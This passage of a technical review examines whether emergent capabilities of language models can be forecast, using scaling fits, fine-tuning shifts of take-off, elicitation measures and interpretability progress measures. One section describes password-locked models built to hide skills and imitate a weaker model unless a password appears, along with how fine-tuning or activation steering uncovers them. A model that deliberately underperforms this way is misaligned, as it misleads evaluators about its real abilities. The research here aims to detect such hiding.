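The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the eight and must be partly due to luck. Even with 1,600 samples on each of the 164 HumanEval problems, the measured score would probably have a standard error of around half a percent of its value, ten times the reported error. Fitting a curve to each question reduced the error on three of the tests but doubled it on Emoji Movie.

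Still, Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability, so by Wei and colleagues' definition it should not have been predictable from smaller models at all. An error of 9% or 19% is small by that standard.

The forecast also covers a short distance. The target model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used for the fit, and took about 2.5 times as much training compute. On Date Understanding and Emoji Movie, the target model still succeeds less than once in 250 attempts. So the experiment shows that the early points predict another early point, but not that the line continues through a take-off. Hu and colleagues say they have not extended the predictions to much larger models, such as those with ten billion parameters or more.

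### When growth speeds up

Some tasks did not follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues call it accelerated emergence when a task's curve on the double-logarithmic scale gets steeper as models grow. They found it on five of the eight tests with odd patterns (called unnatural in-context learning), including the one on rewriting dates with exclamation marks. On another test in the group, two-digit arithmetic, larger models tended to do worse.

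With 20 questions per test and at most seven models, the exact shape of these curves is uncertain. But the possibility matters for any forecast, and the paper's two theorems help explain when to expect it.

One theorem concerns tasks with several steps. If each step's success probability follows the law and all steps must succeed, then

−ln p = c₁N^−α₁ + c₂N^−α₂ + …

The slope of the double-logarithmic curve at any size is an average of the steps' exponents, weighted by each step's share of −ln p at that size. As models grow, the terms with large exponents shrink fastest, so the step with the smallest exponent makes up more and more of −ln p, and the curve flattens. It stays straight only if all the exponents are equal.

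This result is surprising because many people explain take-offs by chains of steps. A chain produces a sudden-looking rise on an ordinary plot, but a straight line fitted to its early points would overestimate the later scores. The theorem assumes that every step follows the law. If one step accelerates, the whole chain can too, so the result does not rule out multi-step reasoning as part of the explanation.

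The other theorem assumes the model has two or more separate mechanisms for solving the same task and takes the success probability of the best one. Hu and colleagues describe this as majority voting, although their formula takes the maximum. Each mechanism follows its own straight line on the double-logarithmic scale. Once a steeper line gives more successes, the model switches to it, and growth on that scale speeds up.

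Suppose −ln p is 10 · N^−0.1 for one mechanism and 40 · N^−0.5 for the other, where N is the model's size divided by the smallest model's size. The table shows each mechanism alone, a model that uses whichever is better, and, for comparison, a task that needs both in sequence.

| Size N | Slow mechanism | Fast mechanism | Better of the two | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045% | practically 0 | 0.0045% | practically 0 |
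| 10 | 0.036% | 0.0003% | 0.036% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.18% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 28% | 28% | 0.19% |

The two mechanisms are equally successful at N = 32, where each succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. A forecaster with data up to that size would see a straight line, extend it to N = 1,000, and predict a success rate of 0.7%, when the true rate is 28%. More samples would only make the forecaster more confident in the wrong line. Reading the successful answers might help if the two mechanisms leave different traces, but at N = 10 the slow mechanism succeeds about a hundred times as often as the fast one, so examples of the fast one would be rare.

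There is little evidence that real models work this way. Hu and colleagues fitted a smooth blend of two lines to the accelerating tests, and it matched better than one line. But a blend has four adjustable numbers and a line has two, so we would expect it to match better anyway. Hu and colleagues call their check superficial and leave open what the mechanism is. They also warn that a stronger, still unknown mechanism could take over from the one behind any early trend.

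### Do trends in task scores hold at larger scale?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI, says that researchers cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make emergence easier to forecast, and that they disagree about how unpredictable these jumps in capability are. Meanwhile, several groups have tested forecasts on larger models and over longer distances than Hu and colleagues did, with some good results.

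Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that accuracy follows

−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

where C is the training compute and A and α are fitted for each benchmark. This is the curve of Hu and colleagues with compute in place of model size. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They then predicted models that they had kept out of the fit and that used up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest fitted ones. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was about two percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on the grade-school mathematics of GSM8K.

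But they fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above guessing, because lower scores varied too much, so the fit excludes the plateau. Of the four scores in the table for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, only the 5.99% on HumanEval would be high enough to use. Krajewski and colleagues also report that forecasts become reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. When a task's scores are still flat, that amount is roughly what a forecaster is trying to find out.

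A more flexible curve, which can bend at a certain amount of compute, fit the smaller runs more closely on average but predicted the larger ones slightly less well. Forecasters of accelerated growth generally face this problem. They need a flexible curve to describe a bend, but if the bend lies beyond the data, the extra flexibility mostly fits noise.

Predictions from model ladders reach further. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the benchmark accuracy of two larger models with 7 and 13 billion. The larger models used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the biggest model in the ladder, and the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two of them. The method first predicts the loss on the correct answer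 from model size and data, then converts this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. On four of eight benchmarks, both predictions were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. The average error over all eight was about four points.

The answer format contributed to this success. Bhagia and colleagues scored the text of each answer option, which gives a signal even in small models. They note that models cannot answer with a letter until they have several billion parameters, so most of the models in the ladder would have scored at chance in that format. They also added an artificial data point, perfect accuracy at zero loss, to keep the S-curve sensible on tasks where the small models were too weak to define its upper part.

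Bhagia and colleagues found a warning sign for bad forecasts. They measured how much a small model's answer loss fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Tasks with large fluctuations tended to have large forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82. A developer can measure these fluctuations before training the larger model.

The two groups disagree on whether to predict accuracy directly. Krajewski and colleagues found that fitting a curve from compute to accuracy worked better than predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss, which compounds the errors of two fits. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points. Both results could hold because the experiments differed. For this comparison, Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed and extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute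 of their fitted runs. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the accuracy of models that were far larger and trained on much more data for their size. Neither result shows which method would do better on a task where accuracy is still zero.

The most direct attempt to deal with flat questions is by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, a group at ByteDance. They asked a series of small models each question 100 times and grouped questions whose success rates grew in similar ways. For each group, they fitted

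accuracy = g + (1 − g) · exp(−aC^−b − c)

which again resembles the curve of Hu and colleagues, with g for guessing and c for questions that even very large models will miss. Applied to a model with 70 billion parameters, the method had an average error of 1.55% across eight benchmarks.

The method removes groups of questions that show no growth in the small models, predicts the score on the rest, and then converts that into a score for the whole test. Xu and colleagues justify the conversion by noting that the flat and the growing questions usually belong to the same types, so scores on the two should rise in a consistent order. The flat questions therefore contribute nothing to the forecast of their own take-off. This is a sensible way around the plateau if the test contains easier questions of the same kind, but it cannot work if every question is flat, because there is no growth to extrapolate.

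Xu and colleagues chose this route partly because they consider the massive sampling of PassUntil too expensive. The price is coarser resolution.

### Averages, single tasks and single runs

An accurate prediction of the average score can hide poor predictions for individual tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports accurate predictions of the average score of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but much noisier ones for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed the 46 tasks in that data and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores worsened with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or jumped.

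The 39% depends on a strict criterion. A task counts as predictable only if its score lies close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. An S-curve counts as a jump, even though the logistic model predicts an S-curve and Bhagia and colleagues fit one. So the figure shows that straight-line fits often fail, but other methods might still predict some of the remaining 61% of tasks.

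They also found that the same test can show a clear trend in one data set and not in another, which is harder to work around. Two research groups trained models on the same collection of web text and tested them on CommonsenseQA. In one group's results the score rose and fell with scale, and in the other's it followed a clean trend. The groups used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. Another test, BoolQ, seemed to have no trend in one data set because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A forecaster with only that data could easily have concluded that the ability wasn't improving.

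Chance also limits how far ahead an early trend can reach. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that were trained to add numbers and then tested on longer ones. At many model sizes, runs that differed only in their random seed formed two clusters, one that did fairly well on the longer sums and one that did badly. The same training recipe could show a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

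Suppose the share of training runs in the successful cluster grows from 10% at one model size to 50% at a larger size and 90% at a third. The average over many runs rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model of each size sees a jump at a size determined largely by luck. The best possible forecast for the next model is a probability of success, which a single run can hardly confirm or refute. Developers rarely train a frontier model twice, so they would not learn whether the jump was due to chance or would appear at the same size in every run.

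*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves fits all tasks. It instead trains a neural network on published checkpoints to extend accuracy curves, using past accuracy and token-level losses as input. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for logistic curves. This is a substantial improvement for tasks whose accuracy already carries some information, but an average over 66 tasks does not show how well the network predicts the end of a plateau.

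Some decisions don't require a forecast of the score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) aims to rank models using measurements from a single pass over expert solutions. As with rBridge, a developer can use this method to see which of two models is ahead, but not to predict when a capability will take off.

### How far loss itself can be extended

Because task scores are so irregular, many forecasters extrapolate pretraining loss and then look up which abilities models have at that loss. Du and colleagues, for example, put the threshold for MMLU at a loss of about 2.2. Once a smaller model has crossed such a threshold, a developer can estimate when a larger one will reach it.

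The forecast therefore depends on how far the loss curve can be extended. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million, about eight times as large. They obtained an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but could not see one with only four. Curves fitted to independent sets of 128 runs agreed near the data but diverged further out. Extrapolation over about one order of magnitude worked, but the loss at which a model would finally level off remained very uncertain.

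They also found that small models are much harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer puts the same modest effort into tuning every size, the small models will tend to fall further short of their best than the large ones. The trend then looks steeper than it is, and a forecast based on it predicts gains too early.

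The link between loss and abilities also has exceptions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities as long as the training data stay the same. But Xu and colleagues found that, at equal training loss, smaller models could beat larger ones on the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval. At the same loss, models trained with a gradually falling learning rate did worse on GSM8K than models trained with a constant one. A loss threshold estimated from one series of models may therefore be slightly wrong for the next, even if the loss forecast is perfect.

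## Can fine-tuning show a capability before prompting does?

Nobody can forecast from a loss threshold while every existing model still scores at chance. Snell and colleagues tried to get around this by fine-tuning the weak models, which means training them briefly on a small set of examples of the task, before testing them.

The researchers tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open language models, at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They prompted each checkpoint with a few worked examples before the question, then tested it again after fine-tuning. In both cases, scores stayed flat across the weaker checkpoints and then rose, but after fine-tuning the rise began at weaker checkpoints. With more fine-tuning examples, it began at even weaker ones.

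Checkpoints from models of different sizes scored similarly at the same pretraining loss, both when prompted and when fine-tuned. A forecaster can therefore collect all the data from successive checkpoints of one training run instead of training a series of models.

### From a bend to a forecast

Snell and colleagues describe the score with a bent line:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the steepness of the rise. E is the loss at the take-off, where the line bends. Suppose B is 25%, E is 1.8, and the score rises by 10 percentage points for every 0.1 that the loss falls below E. A model with a loss of 1.9 then scores 25%, and one with a loss of 1.6 scores 45%. Real scores probably follow a smoother curve, but a bent line gives a definite take-off point to predict.

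A second formula describes how the bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

The numbers k, α and C come from the data. With k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.8, the bend moves like this:

| Examples (D) | Loss at take-off, E(D) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 1.91 |
| 1,000 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 2.22 |

Suppose the available checkpoints have losses from 2.4 down to 1.95. Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 examples would produce a bend within that range, but fine-tuning on 100 examples or prompting with five would not. The forecaster has to extrapolate from the two visible bends to estimate the loss at which the five-example prompt would produce one.

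In practice, Snell and colleagues did not locate each bend separately. They put the second formula into the first and fitted all the scores at once:

score = A · max(k · log(D)^α + C − L, 0) + B

They gave more weight to runs with few examples, because these are closest to the prompted case. They also included the prompted scores, which are all near chance but show that take-off has not happened yet. They added a term that lets the floor rise after fine-tuning, since a model can learn simple shortcuts from the examples. On GSM8K, for example, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

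To get the forecast, Snell and colleagues set D to the number of examples in the prompt, which was between five and seven. The exact value matters little because the curve is nearly flat there. In the example above, replacing 5 with 50 moves the bend by only 0.06. They also found that values from 1 to ten times the prompt size gave similar forecasts.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

They tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether a model can tell if English sentences are grammatical. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the two larger models to find the actual take-off.

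The losses are in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. A model with a loss 0.1 nats lower gives the correct next token a probability about 10.5% higher, on a geometric average. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the actual take-off.

| Test | Forecast loss at take-off | Actual loss at take-off | Error | Longest lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
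| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9-fold |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9-fold |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3-fold |

The errors come from fits to all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. For the last column, Snell and colleagues left out the latest checkpoints one by one until the forecasts failed. They then compared the compute behind the best remaining checkpoint with the compute of the first model past take-off. If a developer's training compute quadruples every year, a fourfold lead gives a year's notice and a twofold lead gives six months.

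A tolerance of 0.1 nats is large in terms of compute. In the LLaMA 2 series, Meta's open language models, the 13-billion-parameter model has a loss of about 1.675 and the 34-billion-parameter model about 1.575. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the 0.1-nat difference took about 2.6 times the compute. Losses in different model families aren't strictly comparable, but a forecast counted as successful can evidently be wrong by a factor of two or more in compute. The MMLU forecast with the 4.3-fold lead missed by 0.076 nats, roughly a factor of two by this conversion.

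Still, these are forecasts of a take-off from models that had barely begun to improve, if at all, whereas most of the task-score forecasts in the previous section needed scores that were already rising. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on abilities that had already taken off.

### Where the method breaks

The forecasts depended heavily on which runs were used to fit them. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on two random samples of every size. On CommonsenseQA, fitting only the runs from the first set of samples gave a forecast error of 1.56 nats, while fitting only those from the second gave 0.035. The take-off was at 1.83 nats, so the first forecast was too far off to be useful.

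Leaving out the three smallest amounts of fine-tuning data made the forecasts very inaccurate for CommonsenseQA and CoLA, but not for GSM8K and MMLU. On MMLU, leaving out the two largest amounts produced an error of about one nat. The number of checkpoints had a less predictable effect. On CommonsenseQA, three well-spaced checkpoints gave an error of 0.037 nats, while three others from the same run gave 1.66.

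Without a larger model to check against, a forecaster would have to recognise such failures from the uncertainty estimate. Snell and colleagues estimate uncertainty by sampling many sets of parameters that fit the data about equally well, but these estimates don't help much. Without the last three checkpoints, the MMLU forecast missed by 0.66 nats, and at least 95% of the sampled forecasts missed by half a nat or more. Even with all the data, the actual take-off lay outside the 90% interval on two of the four tests, MMLU and CoLA.

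Another problem with the GSM8K result is that three of the small checkpoints used in the fit were already past take-off, according to the estimate based on the larger models. They scored below 3%, so nobody could have known this without the larger models. When Snell and colleagues left out the last three checkpoints, the error was 0.110 nats, just over the limit. When they left out four, it fell to 0.044. The 3.9-fold lead comes from that last fit, after a fit with more data had narrowly failed.

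MMLU has no proper training set, so the models were fine-tuned on its test questions and scored on its validation questions. They did not see the validation questions, but they trained on thousands of very similar ones. Someone forecasting a new kind of capability will rarely have such good training data.

They also compared alternative formulas on the same four tests. Using a power law in D instead of log(D) generally gave worse forecasts, but the formula that does best on four tests may not do best on a fifth. Take-off was known to occur on all four tests, so the experiment can't show how often the method predicts a take-off that never happens.

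Suppose the task is to use a secret code that appears nowhere in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning would teach the model the code, and stronger checkpoints would probably need fewer examples. The fitted formula could then predict a plausible loss at which prompted performance would take off, even though no amount of ordinary pretraining would produce that take-off.

### A forecast nobody can check, and one that is more useful

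Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, using LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models' most likely answers were correct only 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% of the time. Fine-tuning again moved the take-off to weaker models. Using the formula, they estimated that the prompted take-off was about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which they converted to 325 billion parameters, with a range of about 250 to 500 billion. Another way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion.

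Meta's series stops at 70 billion parameters, so the forecast can't be tested on a larger model. The experiment still shows that the shift occurs on a harder task and in larger models. But the conversion adds error because it relies on a loss curve drawn through only four models.

The method looks better suited to comparing training data. A second OpenLLaMA series differs from the first mainly in the text it was trained on. Snell and colleagues correctly predicted from the small checkpoints alone that the second series would take off on MMLU at a higher loss, and therefore earlier. They measured the loss of both series on the same outside text so that the values were comparable. The forecasts were off by 0.028 and 0.007 nats, while the actual difference between the two series was 0.092 nats. A developer who only wants to choose the better dataset can tolerate errors of that size.

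### The same shift in other models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found the same shift in a much wider range of models. They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For MMLU, they fine-tuned on questions from other multiple-choice tests, which avoids training on MMLU itself.

Among models trained before November 2023, MMLU scores took off at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they took off at about 6 × 10²⁰, or 17 times less. A straight-line fit of accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. This supports the observation behind the method, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not try to infer the prompted take-off from the fine-tuned models.

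They also found part of what fine-tuning changes. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same compute by about seven percentage points on MMLU, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its letter. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which are normally scored on the text, newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. So much of the gain on these tests comes from learning to answer multiple-choice questions, and the older models already had the knowledge.

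The formula uses fine-tuning results to predict when a model will succeed from a prompt, assuming its pretraining resembles that of the earlier models. But developers increasingly add question-and-answer material to the pretraining data. If they do this for the next model, some of the fine-tuning in effect happens during pretraining, so prompting may succeed long before the forecast date.

### Does fine-tuning reveal the skill or teach it?

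If fine-tuning teaches a model a skill from scratch, success afterwards is weak evidence of what the model could do before. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change already under way or brings out an ability the model already has.

The take-off kept moving as the amount of fine-tuning data increased, so fine-tuning probably taught the models part of the skill. If they had already had the complete skill, a few examples should have been enough to bring it out, and thousands more should have made little difference. But the same examples that raised the scores of stronger checkpoints left weaker ones at chance, so pretraining must have prepared the stronger checkpoints in some way that their prompted scores didn't show.

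For a forecast, teaching need not be a problem. In the two-factor model, a skill grows faster when it makes up more of the training data. Suppose it accounts for one pretraining example in 100 and for every fine-tuning example, and that nothing else changes. Fine-tuning then grows the skill exactly as pretraining would have done, only 100 times faster. With the growth curve from the first section, the number of fine-tuning steps needed to reach half of full strength is:

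| Pretraining steps so far | Share of full skill strength | Fine-tuning steps to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 36 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 26 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 16 |

Each thousand steps of pretraining reduces the fine-tuning needed by ten steps, so the amount needed reaches zero at step 4,600, when pretraining alone would bring the skill to half strength. This forecast doesn't require knowing the growth law. As long as fine-tuning speeds up the same process by a constant factor, the remaining fine-tuning steps are proportional to the remaining pretraining steps, whether the skill has two factors or three.

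Real fine-tuning will not be this simple. It uses different settings from pretraining, and it can build a skill from parts that pretraining would have combined differently or not at all. A better-pretrained model may also learn any new task faster. If so, needing fewer examples reflects general learning ability rather than hidden progress on this skill.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes controls that address this last problem. The tester fine-tunes only a small random fraction of a model's weights, typically for 100 steps, and checks every ten steps how strongly the model shows the behaviour. The tester divides the result by what the same model reaches when all its weights can change, then repeats the procedure with other behaviours and with models of similar size thought to lack the behaviour. If the suspect model needs far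 fewer weights than the controls, it probably had the behaviour already.

### Counting what fine-tuning adds

One can also ask how much information the model takes from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden skill and a missing one can give identical scores before fine-tuning, and that both can improve with more data. They propose a measure that separates the two better:

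excess description length = sum over examples of (loss on the example before training on it − final test loss)

If the losses use logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose we fine-tune a model on 1,000 four-option questions. It starts by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and ends with a test loss of 0.5 bits. If the loss drops to 0.5 after ten questions, the sum is 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. If it falls in a straight line over all 1,000, the sum is about 750 bits. Both cases have the same scores before and after, but the model had much less to learn in the first.

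*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that a few bits, often from a single example, can bring out a large part of a model's best performance when the model already has the skill. The measure depends on the training method, so a badly chosen learning rate could make a hidden skill look missing. Some of the first bits also go to learning the answer format, and the tester has to distinguish this from learning the skill.

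Restricting the number of trainable weights sets a firmer limit on how much fine-tuning can add to a model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. A complex skill can't fit in so little space, so most of it must have been in the model already.

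Snell and colleagues found a related result for models on the plateau using rank-1 LoRA, a restricted form of fine-tuning. It adjusts a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix through only 6,000 numbers instead of nine million. On MMLU, this moved the take-off about as far as full fine-tuning did. Leaving the weights alone and training only a short string of artificial input in front of the question did not move the take-off, although it helped models that were already past it. So the weights apparently have to change, but not by much. This may not hold for skills that take more than a new format to express, since MMLU's answer format accounts for much of its plateau.

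*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens mechanisms a model already has and seldom builds new ones. If that is generally true, revealing a capability and teaching it differ only in degree, and fine-tuning a model in the middle of a plateau would do some of both.

### Drawing a skill out without training

The objection that fine-tuning might teach the capability doesn't apply if the tester leaves the weights unchanged. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* with small image generators trained on artificial pictures, much like those in the earlier study by Okawa, Lubana and colleagues. The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and the test was to produce small blue ones.

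Park and colleagues follow training in "concept space", a graph with one axis for each property, such as colour and size. Early in training, a model asked for a small blue circle moves towards a combination it has seen, such as a small red circle. Later its path turns sharply towards the right combination. They suspected that the model could already combine colour and size at the turn, even though it still drew the wrong picture.

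Two methods tested this at checkpoints throughout training. The first added or subtracted the component for "blue" or "small" in the model's internal representation of the request. The second exaggerated the request, asking for a stronger blue than any in the training data. In all five runs, the model produced small blue circles with both methods from about step 6,000. With ordinary requests, some runs succeeded only at around step 8,000, and others never did.

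The gap was therefore about 2,000 steps, a quarter of the training that the successful runs needed. An exaggerated request pushes the model towards blue, but it contains no information about how to combine that colour with a small circle, so the model must have had that ability already. A further experiment suggests that the model could not yet process ordinary requests properly. Park and colleagues took the part of the network that processes the request from the final checkpoint and put it into earlier ones. Ordinary requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions.

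The interventions revealed the skill earlier, but none worked before about step 6,000, after which their success rate also rose steeply.

They also can't be used to predict when ordinary requests will start to work. On the celebrity photographs of CelebA, Park and colleagues asked for women with hats, a combination missing from the training data. Interventions began to produce them after about 500,000 steps, but ordinary requests still had not after two million. The delay between having a skill and showing it can evidently be very long, at least in these models. Their other experiments used simple shapes with two or three independent properties, and Park and colleagues caution that real concepts are often related in more complicated ways.

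### Skills hidden on purpose

Researchers can test methods for finding hidden skills by deliberately hiding a skill in a language model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to use certain skills only if the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because the researchers know which skills are hidden, they can check whether a method reveals them without the password.

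In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on models of this kind. Fine-tuning worked best and prompting with examples worked moderately well, according to a summary of the paper. Steering the model's internal activations, the closest equivalent to Park and colleagues' interventions, was not effective. Hofstätter and colleagues also hid skills with circuit breaking, a more resistant technique, and report that on APPS, only fine-tuning and training the model not to refuse brought these skills back.

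This is good evidence that prompting alone can badly underestimate a model's abilities, and that fine-tuning is the better check. It is weaker evidence about the plateau, because the locked models had fully acquired their skills before the researchers hid them. A model on the plateau may have only part of a skill, which fine-tuning may miss.

The result of a fine-tuning test also depends on the skill and resources of whoever runs it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a test team's results indicate an upper limit on what human adversaries could achieve only if the team is more capable than they are. The same post suggests that developers repeat their tests as training methods improve, which they can do as long as the model stays secure on their own servers. With better methods, a model that failed a fine-tuning test last year could pass one this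 year even if its original weights haven't changed.

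## Can measurements inside a network time the take-off?

Fine-tuning can bring out a skill that prompting misses, but it changes the model. Someone who knows which part of a network produces a skill can measure that part's growth without altering the weights. An early attempt tracked weight movement in networks learning parity, but nobody used it to make a forecast. Later researchers knew more about what to measure, because they had reverse-engineered small transformers to learn how the finished network solves its task.

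Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied another case of grokking in a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums start again from zero at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but it kept failing on the rest until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

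### Adding by rotation

The finished network represents each number as a rotation. For a number a and a frequency k, the angle is 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and a sum that passes 113 simply completes another turn. The network's score for each possible answer c is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five frequencies, which in the main network are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. If c is one too high, they are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour −2.0.

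Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting parts of the network's computation. Removing everything except the key frequencies from the output cut the loss by 70%. When they instead blocked the directions that carry those frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. So the network relies almost entirely on these five rotations.

They then built two measures from the circuit and applied them to earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the output, which shows how well the network would do with its rotation circuit alone. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training examples. A network that has memorised its examples hardly needs the circuit, so removing the frequencies barely raises the loss. The excluded loss rises as the network comes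 to depend on the circuit.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit grows for thousands of epochs without any visible improvement in test loss. The jump comes only when weight decay removes the memorised answers that were interfering with the circuit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay prunes the frequencies that the solution doesn't need.

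However, both measures require the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network, so an observer in the middle of training wouldn't know which frequencies to keep. The 56 available frequencies allow 3.8 million possible sets of five, and another training run may produce a different set.

They also tracked the Gini coefficient, which here shows how unequally the network's weights are spread over the frequencies. Using it requires less knowledge, because one only has to know that a few frequencies will end up dominating. But it rose sharply during cleanup, as test loss dropped, so it gave much less warning.

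Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen, even using the restricted loss, because nobody knows how low that loss must fall first. The jump also depends on conditions outside the circuit. Their networks never grokked this task without weight decay or some other regularisation.

A measure designed for modular addition does not necessarily work for a closely related task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied several modular operations and found that the useful indicator for addition was how few frequencies dominate a layer, while for multiplication it was the balance between sine and cosine components.

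### One attention head before another

Language models have a circuit that researchers understand almost as well. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how it lets a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the same text. Suppose a story mentions "Orla Quist" once and the word "Orla" turns up again a page later. A good guess for the next word is "Quist", even if the name never occurred in the training data. Two attention heads in successive layers can produce this guess, treating each name as one token:

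1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Quist" now carries the information that "Orla" came just before.
2. At the second "Orla", an induction head attends to positions that carry the mark "preceded by Orla". It finds "Quist" there and raises that word's probability.

The induction head depends on information from the previous-token head, so if the previous-token head forms first, its appearance might be a sign that induction is close.

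*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, turned this into a forecasting rule. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seed, on an artificial language in which sequences sometimes repeat. The rule raised an alarm when a score for attention to the preceding token reached 0.10 in the first layer. Howe defined take-off as the point where the model's advantage in predicting repeated sequences reached 2 nats and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

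The models took off between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The median delay after the alarm was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The rank correlation between alarm time and take-off time was 0.977, where 1 would mean that the runs took off in exactly the same order as their alarms.

Howe compared this with an alarm based on the training loss, using the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight. The loss alarm had the same rank correlation, 0.977, but a median lead of only 50 steps. It ranked the runs well because it detected each take-off as the take-off began. A correlation reported without a lead time is therefore little evidence of whether a measure can give warning.

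Howe used half of the runs to set an interval and the other half to test it. The resulting rule, that take-off comes between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, held in all 15 test runs. It also held in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. A window based only on the results of the original 30 runs would have to span 1,750 steps to cover them all, and reading the first head narrowed this to 300.

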